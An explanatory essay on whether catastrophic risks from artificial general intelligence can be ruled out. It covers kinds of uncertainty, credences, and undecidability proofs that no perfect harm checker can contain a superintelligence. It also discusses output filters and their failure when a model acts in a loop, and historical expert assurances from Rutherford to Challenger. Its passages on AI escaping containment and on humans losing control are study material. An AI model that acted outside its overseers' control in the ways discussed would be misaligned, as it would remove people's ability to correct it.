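# Can the Risks of an Unprecedented Technology Be Ruled Out? Uncertainty, Forecasting and Artificial General Intelligence

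## What does it mean to rule a risk out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who have studied the matter disagree about whether it could end in catastrophe. Most engineering risks are easier to argue about because engineers can study past failures, such as bridge collapses. A new kind of technology has no such record, and it may do things nobody anticipated. Much of the argument about AGI is therefore about what it would take to rule out or establish the dangers of such a technology.

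People often confuse having no good evidence that a technology will cause a catastrophe with having good evidence that it will not. Someone who has never looked underneath a used car can honestly say he has no evidence of a problem with the brakes, but he has to look before he can say they are sound.

AI developers have had to write this difference into their safety rules. Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy for its Claude models set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stricter safeguards. Under the rules in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply those safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it applied stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and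 nuclear weapons, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. In the same announcement, it ruled out the need for even stricter safeguards.

OpenAI met the same problem in 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and attack them with little or no human guidance. Three days later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical either. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that after more evidence and further evaluations the company believed Astra did meet the threshold. In August it was true that nobody had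 shown Astra to be Critical, but that was not evidence that Astra was safe. One case does not show that such suspicions usually come true.

### Four claims that sound alike

A speaker who says that AI will not cause a catastrophe may be making any of four claims.

1. It is impossible. Something about physics or about the system's construction excludes it, as the lack of a radio prevents a pocket calculator from sending messages.
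2. It is negligible given the stakes. It could happen, but the chance is so small that ignoring it is reasonable even after allowing for how bad it would be.
3. It is unlikely. The speaker expects it not to happen. A one-in-ten chance is unlikely in this sense, and so is one in a million.
4. It is unproven. Nobody has made a convincing case that it will happen.

Ruling a risk out means establishing that it is impossible, or negligible given the stakes. A confident reassurance is the claim that someone can do this for a catastrophe. Calling a risk "unlikely" or "unproven" is a weaker claim, often correct and sometimes useful, but listeners can be misled if a speaker defends "unproven" and they hear "negligible". A risk that nobody has ruled out may still be very improbable, so "you can't rule it out" is not an argument that it will happen.

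Anthropic's log of changes to its policy contains an unusually frank example of the gap. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Whether a probability is negligible depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could recover from it. A kettle might have a one in a thousand chance of burning out in its first year. A maker that sells a million of them expects about a thousand complaints, sets money aside for refunds and studies the returned kettles to improve the next model. A household that gets a bad one is annoyed and buys another. If a technology has the same chance of killing everyone, the average loss is about eight million deaths, since about eight billion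 people are alive. Even that average understates how bad the gamble is, because in 999 cases out of a thousand nobody dies, and in the remaining case nobody is left to be compensated or to learn from the failure.

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, explained how a business can group many similar hazards until the losses become a predictable cost. He accepted that someone might reasonably treat a case on its own when a whole fortune, or a life, depended on it. Safety engineers build the same concern into their definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply that definition to AI. If one multiplies the two, a one-in-eight-billion chance of killing everybody counts the same as one expected death. Multiplication is only one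 of several decision rules, and not everyone accepts it for extreme cases, but it gives an idea of how small a "negligible" probability may have to be. Experiments can't settle where to draw the line, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to bear. Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0 in rain tomorrow is certain that it will stay dry, and someone with a credence of 1 is certain that it will rain. Most people's credences usually fall somewhere in between. A credence describes how confident the person is, whether that confidence is based on a century of weather records or on a hunch.

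Credences let us say when finding no evidence of danger is itself evidence of safety. Suppose an inspector starts with a credence of 10% that a building has a dangerous fault. She finds nothing in a thorough inspection, of a kind that catches nine such faults in ten and never raises a false alarm. Her credence should fall to about 1%. If she had only glanced at the building, with a one in ten chance of catching the fault, her credence should have fallen only to about 9%. In both cases she can truthfully report that she found no evidence of a fault, but how much her credence should fall depends on how likely she was to find the evidence if the fault had been there. A reassurance that leaves this out is nearly uninformative. If nobody has yet been able to inspect the thing, the credence stays where it was.

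### From known odds to outcomes nobody has thought of

Some credences are better grounded than others, and economists have terms for the different degrees of uncertainty. The least uncertain case is risk in the narrow sense, where both the possible outcomes and their odds are known. Knight's example is the throw of a die, where the chance of a six is one in six. He also included cases where the odds come from records instead of calculation, such as fire insurance. Nobody can say what the true chance is that a particular building will burn on a particular day, but an insurer that covers enough buildings can mostly rely on the overall rate of fires.

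The next rung is Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but nobody can give well-founded probabilities for them. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory knows that the extra capacity may pay for itself or may stand idle. He can work through the figures and reach an estimate, but he cannot check it against similar cases because his market, product and year are too particular. Knight drew the distinction because such situations are close to unique, so one cannot form a group of instances and count. The definition based on a known list of outcomes comes from later economic theory, and *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) sets it out alongside a further rung.

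That further rung is unawareness, where some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone involved, so the list of outcomes is incomplete. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming, who asks a decision tool for advice. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct, but that path has no trees. When the storm breaks, the hiker has no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. If he had been weighing only how long each path would take, more accurate distances would not have helped him. Knight allowed for something like this when he ended a list of what makes conduct uncertain with occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected" that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

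Unawareness makes it especially hard to rule a risk out. The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that it comes by a listed route plus the probability that it comes by an unlisted one. An analyst who shows that every listed route is very unlikely has still not estimated the second probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for the most advanced AI systems, analysts cannot fully list the harms whose frequency they would want to estimate. It contrasts this with medicine. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how much harm it does, so if a new drug may cause it, the open question is how often. The paper also notes that medicine needed more than a century of shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems before drug harms could be counted. So people can move a hazard down the ladder with enough work and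 time.

The economists Kay and King, in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), instead divide uncertainty into resolvable and radical. Uncertainty is resolvable if one can look the answer up (the capital of Pennsylvania) or describe it with known odds (a roulette wheel), and radical if one can do neither. Radical uncertainty includes unawareness, but also vagueness, ill-defined problems and lack of information. One of their examples is Covid-19. Pandemics were a widely recognised risk, but, as they point out, nobody knew enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Carpenter and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which some events are beyond anyone's conception. "Deep uncertainty" is the umbrella term for cases in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the outcomes, the model or the probabilities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024)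 lists deep, severe, Knightian and radical uncertainty as names that different authors have given to much the same condition.

The difference in vocabulary reflects a substantive disagreement. King and Kay think it misguided to suppose that people attach subjective probabilities to all possible future events, and say that the habit produces spurious precision. Someone who reasons in credences can reply that people have to act anyway, and that anyone who acts is betting at some odds, whether or not they write them down. Knight offers some support to both sides. He found it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a business judgment is correct. But he also observed that business people constantly make such estimates, in the form of a fraction, and that for a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

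Both can be right, because a probability can have more than one use. A person can always state a credence, and a rough one is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Ruling out a catastrophe requires a much better-supported one, because it means claiming that the probability is below some very small figure. An estimate of one in a million based on a hunch doesn't have the authority of the same estimate based on counting.

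### Chance in the world and ignorance in the observer

Some uncertainty seems to belong to the world and some to the person looking at it. Knight imagines an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are there, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they bet on the next draw, the first will put the chance of red at one in two and the second at three in four, though the urn is the same. Knight lets a third man look inside without counting, and his estimate will be better than the first man's but worse than the second's. Even the uncertainty about a die may belong to the observer, since a determinist will say that dice made alike and thrown alike must fall alike, and that "one in six" only measures our ignorance of the throw. Knight did not accept that, but in practice it matters less than whether anybody could get more information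 before betting.

Touzet and colleagues judge that uncertainty about AI is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from the observer's lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers also create modern AI systems by fitting billions or trillions of internal values to data, rather than by assembling parts whose function they chose, so they have no blueprint of how the result works. The uncertainty about Astra was of this kind. Its evaluators' knowledge changed between August and September, and a probability of, say, 50% in August would have described what OpenAI knew rather than randomness in the model.

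Ignorance is sometimes easier to reduce than chance, but Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to persist for as long as developers build AI in the present way. If no available inquiry can remove an uncertainty before a decision is due, that uncertainty is irreducible for the person deciding. The future of AGI also depends on choices that companies and governments have not yet made, so some of the facts we would like to know do not exist yet.

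### AGI, catastrophe and the dispute

"AGI" has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures both with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes a weak sense, general-purpose AI at about the average human level, from a full sense, AI that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better without supervision. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to several popular definitions, partly on the ground that human cognition is not itself general.

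Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the standard used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems in a 2025 study do not meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because they are very strong in knowledge but seriously weak in areas such as storing long-term memories. The same systems might have done much better on a standard based only on average performance. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. This definition lies between the weak and the full sense and does not require the system to resemble a human mind.

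Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a comparable irreversible loss, such as humans permanently losing control over how societies run. Human extinction is the extreme case. The definition covers catastrophes caused by an AI system acting outside anyone's control and by people using one to build a weapon. It excludes many serious harms, such as fraud or lost jobs, and does not assume that only AGI could cause a catastrophe.

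The dispute is about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe in this sense, and how sure anyone can be. Some people dismiss the idea because they think the systems are tools, the scenarios are science fiction, or engineers will fix the problems as they come up. Others say that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone uses methods like today's to build AI much more capable than people. A third view is that current knowledge does not justify such confidence in either direction. Carpenter and colleagues come close to this view. They say that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is indeterminate. As a check on both complacency and overreaction, they propose that some people write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters then price them. The third view does not imply fifty-fifty odds, and someone who holds it can think catastrophe rather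 unlikely. Its holders still have to show that the arguments on either side do not justify their authors' confidence, and one sound proof that the danger is negligible would refute it.

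## Why can the makers of a new technology not list everything it might do?

A proof that the danger from AGI is negligible would have to cover every route to catastrophe, including any that nobody has thought of. Philosophers, computer scientists and scholars of technology policy have given several reasons to think that nobody can list every route, though some of these reasons support weaker conclusions than people claim.

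### Discoveries nobody has made yet

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws we can use to work out its next stages.

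The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper supported it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, by arguing that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. If a chemist could write down today the formula of the antibiotic she will discover next year, and show that it works, she would have discovered it today. The same goes for the effects of an invention, because they depend on what people later learn to do with it. The physicists who built the first laser in 1960 could hardly have foreseen the compact disc, which also needed cheap digital electronics that nobody yet knew how to make.

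But the chemist can still predict that somebody will find a new antibiotic within twenty years, and she may well be right. Scientists can sometimes even predict the details. Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and described several of the missing elements before anyone found them, because his theory already covered them. Scientists can also rule out an outcome without knowing what people will invent. Nobody knows what engines the next century will bring, but physicists are confident that none will put out more energy than it takes in. Popper thought of laws of nature as prohibitions. His argument therefore leaves room for ruling out an AI catastrophe if someone finds a law that forbids it, but not by checking that every future invention is harmless.

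Popper also explained that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which is not true of human society. He warned against confusing laws with trends, since a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change. People rely on a trend when they expect AI to turn out well because earlier technologies did, or when they predict that machines will overpower people by extending a line on a chart.

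### Theories and events nobody thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford draws the related conclusion that scientists today probably miss some alternatives to their theories, because past scientists kept doing so. He calls these missed theories unconceived alternatives. They matter because scientists often argue for a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's account of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and help form the same parts in the offspring. On that view, the parent's body causes the child's resemblance to it. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same line of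 hereditary material.

Critics can answer that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments, so they may search more thoroughly than Darwin could. The inference is also much weaker for some claims than for others. Stanford was concerned with fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly, whereas hardly anyone expects an unconceived alternative to the claim that blood circulates. Forecasts about AGI look more like his cases, because nobody has observed an AGI and people often argue that it will be safe by dismissing the ways it could go wrong one by one. Pessimists can make the same mistake when they find a flaw in each proposed safety method, because a method nobody has proposed may work.

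Carpenter and colleagues included this gap in a model of AI risk. They divide possible catastrophic events into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that have happened. For example, in 2024 the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Such an attack had never happened there, so it belongs to the second group.

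In the model, people may imagine an event before it happens, and they never forget an event they have imagined or observed. If every event has some chance of happening, people will eventually observe them all, though probably far too late for this to be useful. Writing detailed scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, helps people imagine events sooner.

Real organisations do forget, as staff retire and reports go unread. Imagining an event also does not show that it can happen, since people have imagined perpetual motion machines in great detail. And the length of a list of scenarios does not show how much is missing from it. A team that has written 500 scenarios may have covered nearly everything that matters or missed the one that would kill the most people.

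The same authors warn of the Lucretius problem, the essayist Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who in Taleb's retelling wrote of a fool who believes that the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. A town makes this mistake if it builds its flood wall just high enough for the worst flood in its records. Such a wall might be high enough for a while if the records covered a thousand years, but AI has a much shorter record, and none of it comes from AGI.

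### What the theory of computation rules out

Some writers go further and claim that mathematics prevents anyone from predicting what a sufficiently powerful program will do.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram studied tiny programs that behave in complicated ways. One of them, Rule 30, starts with a row of white squares with a single black one in the middle. A fixed rule sets the colour of each square in each new row from the three squares above it, and the middle column soon looks random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out where it ends up than to work through its steps. For many such programs, his evidence was that people had looked for a shortcut and not found one, which does not prove that none exists.

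Even if there is no shortcut for predicting the whole pattern, there may be one for answering the question somebody cares about. In Rule 30, black squares can spread by at most one place per row in each direction, so anyone can tell without running the program that a square 60 places from the middle is still white after 50 steps.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single procedure can correctly answer a question such as "Does this program ever print the letter X?" for every program. The result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any question about what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

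The theorem builds on Alan Turing's earlier result about whether programs stop. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether it would eventually stop or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this argument to a library catalogue that states whether each author will write a sequel, until one author looks up his own entry and does the opposite.

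*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies these results to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. It considers a checker that takes any program, with any input, and reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any program, and call it T. Nobody knows whether T will stop.
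2. Write a larger program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. The larger program harms people if T stops, and does not if T runs for ever.
4. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T. Turing showed that nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible, because it would require such a checker.

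The proof shows that no checker can handle every possible program. Every checker fails on some program, but another checker may succeed on that one, so the proof doesn't identify any program whose safety nobody can establish. For example, a reader can confirm in a few seconds that a program that prints "hello" and stops harms nobody. People who build an AI system need to know about that particular system, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from proving things about it. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

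Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that software engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would not fit within such restrictions, because it would take in the state of the world and could run any program. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it is not a proof. A laptop can also run any program, but no program on it can switch on an oven that it isn't connected to. The analogy is weaker for a machine that talks to people, who might switch on the oven for it. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that people are confident, for practical purposes, that their phone apps will not start a nuclear war, although nobody has proved it. They doubt that the same kind of confidence would carry over to superintelligence.

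Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem may not apply to containment. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs, and Fox thinks that containment also depends on how the program gets from input to output. For example, a program might write a secret into its memory, where someone could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Another program could give the same answers without writing down the secret. Fox does not claim to have shown that a general test for containment exists, and he suspects that none does.

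Melo and colleagues think developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe, instead of building an arbitrary system and trying to prove it safe afterwards. They point out that a neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs to check. There are more possible inputs of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, than atoms in the observable universe.

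Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, a filter that judges each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless stock reply. Someone would still have to write a program that recognises harm, which they say is the main difficulty. The preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), adds that the guarantee can fail if developers run the model in a loop, so that it keeps acting on its own outputs. The loop may never end, and a filter that checks each output separately does not check the whole sequence. A counter that forces the system to stop would prevent an endless loop.

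AI that rewrites its own code would be harder to check. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed system at one moment, although this may take impractically long. Because the result concerns a single method for all systems, a developer could try to avoid it by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita replies that every such restriction makes the system less general, the checks longer, or the guarantee less exact.

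Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the same kind of undecidability to argue that misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from human values, is mathematically inevitable in sufficiently general AI. But even if no procedure can correctly sort every system into aligned and misaligned, some systems may still be aligned. These theorems rule out a program that vets every future AI without error, but they do not show that people cannot control AGI.

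### Behaviour that developers train instead of writing

The way developers build AI creates a more practical obstacle. A programmer who writes a tax calculator decides what it should do with a negative income. If she forgets, she can find where the rule is missing in the code. Developers of modern AI have no such rules to consult, so they study the trained model to find out what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its behaviour, but Touzet and colleagues consider its results limited so far. They also think that watching a model in a laboratory is unlikely to show for certain how it will behave with real users or alongside other AI systems.

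Users add possibilities because they try things that the developer did not. Other systems add more, and even simple programs can surprise their owners when they interact. Suppose that one bookseller's program always charges 27% more than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first. Either rule is harmless on its own, but together they raise the price by about 26% each round, so a £20 book costs nearly £200 after ten rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each bookseller knew only their own. Checking for such interactions among 100 different systems would mean examining 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

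Carpenter and colleagues are probably right that nobody can anticipate every pathway from AI to extreme harm, at least if each detailed story counts as a separate pathway. But a safeguard can sometimes block pathways that nobody has listed. An archivist cannot list every way a fire could start in a sealed storeroom, but she can prevent ordinary fires by replacing most of the oxygen with nitrogen. Doing the same for AGI would mean removing something that every pathway to catastrophe needs, and nobody has established what that would be.

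### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with waiting for more information, now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have restricted cars without upsetting many people, but it had little reason to expect traffic jams or distant suburbs. By 1960 it could see both, but thousands of residents had bought houses they could reach only by car.

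The dilemma describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. Manufacturers used CFC gases in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists realised that the gases damage the ozone layer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, and later to end most of it. This was easier because substitutes were available or within reach. With AI, whether a company can withdraw a model depends largely on how it releases it. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, at least until too many hospitals or banks rely on it, but it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

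Collingridge's dilemma explains why it matters when a technology's unknown effects are discovered. People may learn of an effect only after the easiest time to act on it has passed.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

When people call the uncertainty about a technology irreducible, they may mean any of three things.

1. It is irreducible in principle, so no inquiry could remove it. The detailed content of future discoveries is like this if Popper is right. So is the lack of a perfect checker for all programs.
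2. People can reduce it only by building the thing. Until somebody has trained a particular model, nobody can watch how that model behaves, and until people use it nobody can watch what they do with it.
3. People could reduce it now by research, but they haven't yet done so. The two booksellers could have compared their pricing rules. Researchers can study existing models, improve interpretability and write down scenarios that nobody has considered.

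Most of the uncertainty about how AI systems behave seems to be of the last two kinds. Touzet and colleagues attribute it largely to missing knowledge, and the theorems about computation don't prevent people from studying a particular system. How much of the uncertainty belongs to each kind is harder to say. If interpretability improved enough, a developer might learn from a small model what can now be learned only from a large one. But no one can know in advance what people will discover or decide, and those discoveries and decisions matter more in longer-range forecasts.

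Effects that can be discovered only by building a technology are the most awkward for anyone deciding whether to build AGI. In most industries, makers ordinarily discover such effects by building a prototype. A kettle maker, for example, can boil one dry and look at the damage. A developer who has to decide before building AGI cannot test it first. Weaker AI systems can serve as prototypes only as far as AGI resembles them.

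Sceptics can fairly object that uncertainties called "irreducible" often just haven't been studied yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. By the 1860s astronomers were working it out from the dark lines in starlight. Fox recalls similar mistakes about computers, including the prediction that no machine would ever beat a top-ranked professional at Go. So anyone who calls an uncertainty irreducible in principle should explain why people can't reduce it, as Turing did. Difficulty alone is a poor reason to stop studying an uncertainty, but the sceptics' objection offers no reassurance until someone has studied it.

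## How reliable have expert assurances about new technology been?

Few people can check an argument about nuclear physics or rocket engines, so most of us rely on experts. Nobody knows how often experts are right when they say that a new technology can't do something dangerous. But historians have documented some of the failures in detail, and in a few fields researchers have measured how far people overestimate their own accuracy.

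### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

Rutherford was more careful than this makes him sound. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as saying that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He had good reasons for saying so. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, firing them used about six million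 times as much energy as the splits released.

That calculation was sound for protons, which a nucleus repels because both have a positive charge. But in 1932 James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron, which has no charge and can reach a nucleus much more easily. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two more, those could strike other nuclei in a chain reaction that would continue without a machine to drive it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, thought of this while walking through London, bothered by Rutherford's remark.

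Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work and wrongly guessed beryllium. Though he had taken the idea more seriously than anyone, he wrote to the British Admiralty in the last days of 1938 asking to withdraw the patent. Two chemists in Berlin had found that month that neutrons split uranium, a process physicists soon named fission. When Szilard heard, he cabled London to disregard his letter. In California, Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, then changed his mind a few hours later when a colleague showed him the signal on an oscilloscope.

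Rutherford had also argued to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on such an old planet. Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission, reasoned similarly in 1939. Because uranium lies in the ground without exploding, he concluded that fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. But the fact that ore doesn't explode is weak evidence about how purified uranium behaves when engineers arrange it with other materials.

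It isn't clear that Rutherford believed his own assurance. Around 1930 he suggested to a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) summarises an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to put off a terrible weapon for as long as possible. In 1936 Rutherford said publicly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy, which fission later provided.

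So Rutherford is a doubtful example of an overconfident expert. He is a better example of how an assurance grows as people repeat it. He had said that nobody yet knew how to get power from atoms, but many people took him to mean that nobody ever would. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, called expectations of such power "the merest moonshine" and left out his qualification about present means and knowledge. In New Zealand, where Rutherford came from, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

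### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

By 1940, physicists knew that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. The correct average is about 2.5 neutrons per split. A chain reaction continues if, on average, at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, but some escape from the uranium, and other atoms absorb some of the rest.

Harrington (1940) told readers of *Scientific American* in *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* about a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. The reaction began and then ran down "like an unwound clock". Harrington attributed this to the neutrons moving too fast to split many more atoms. The French physicists had warned that this might be true only of their set-up, but Harrington added that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

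Whether a fission chain reaction died out or grew depended heavily on the set-up. If every 100 fissions cause 90 more, which cause 81 more, and so on, the reaction has died out after 50 rounds. If every 100 fissions cause 110 more instead, the fiftieth round has nearly 12,000. An experimenter who sees the first result may need only a modest improvement in the set-up to get the second.

Physicists soon made that improvement. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium, but ordinary water also absorbs too many of them. Enrico Fermi's team used very pure graphite instead, and on 2 December 1942 it started a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago. For a bomb, others separated out uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and splits much more readily than the rest, or made a new element, plutonium.

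Some of the best physicists had considered this and thought it impractical. In April 1939 Niels Bohr said that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. He meant that it wouldn't happen, but during the war the United States put an enormous effort into it. In the spring of 1940, at about the time Harrington's article appeared, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons others had assumed.

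Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies extreme risks, discusses the article in *Don't Worry*, on his website aleph.se. He thinks Harrington reported the state of knowledge honestly, and he uses the case to illustrate the common mistake of taking solid evidence that something does not happen under known conditions and concluding that it can't happen at all. He says the argument works only if the conditions cannot be changed, the result extrapolates smoothly to new ones, or the impossibility is relevant to the danger. In 1940 people could change the conditions, and the result did not extrapolate.

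Sandberg joins his three conditions with "or", but the last one seems necessary in every case, because proof that a technology can't do something is reassuring only if the danger depends on its doing that thing. A few years before Rutherford's speech, the American physicist Robert Millikan relied on a limit that didn't rule out the danger. He argued that people could not do any titanic damage with atomic energy, partly because the heavy elements that release energy when they break up are less than 1% of all matter. The figure was fine, but as Badash and colleagues point out, 1% of the Earth's minable crust is a very large amount of material. Millikan also ignored fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. Sandberg's own example is the claim that AI will always make things up. He says this may be true, but people also make things up and can still be dangerous.

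### One in 100,000

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, compared estimates of the danger in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

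Past flights supported the higher estimate. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman set aside the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that because the shuttle carried one, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

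*Challenger* was lost because hot gas got past a rubber O-ring that was supposed to seal a joint in one of the boosters. Gas had damaged these rings on earlier flights, once eroding a ring a third of the way through its radius. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because in a test a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If the first lorry to cross a new bridge cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has a fault that nobody understands, not a safety factor of three. NASA also had a formula to predict the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted.

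NASA officials treated each safe return as more evidence that the space shuttle's O-rings were safe, even though the damage to the rings was evidence that they were not. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

The engineers did not all agree. For the main engines, which worked properly on *Challenger*'s last flight, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer estimated 1 or 2 in 100. So it's too simple to say that engineers got the answer right and managers got it wrong, although the managers' figure was the most optimistic.

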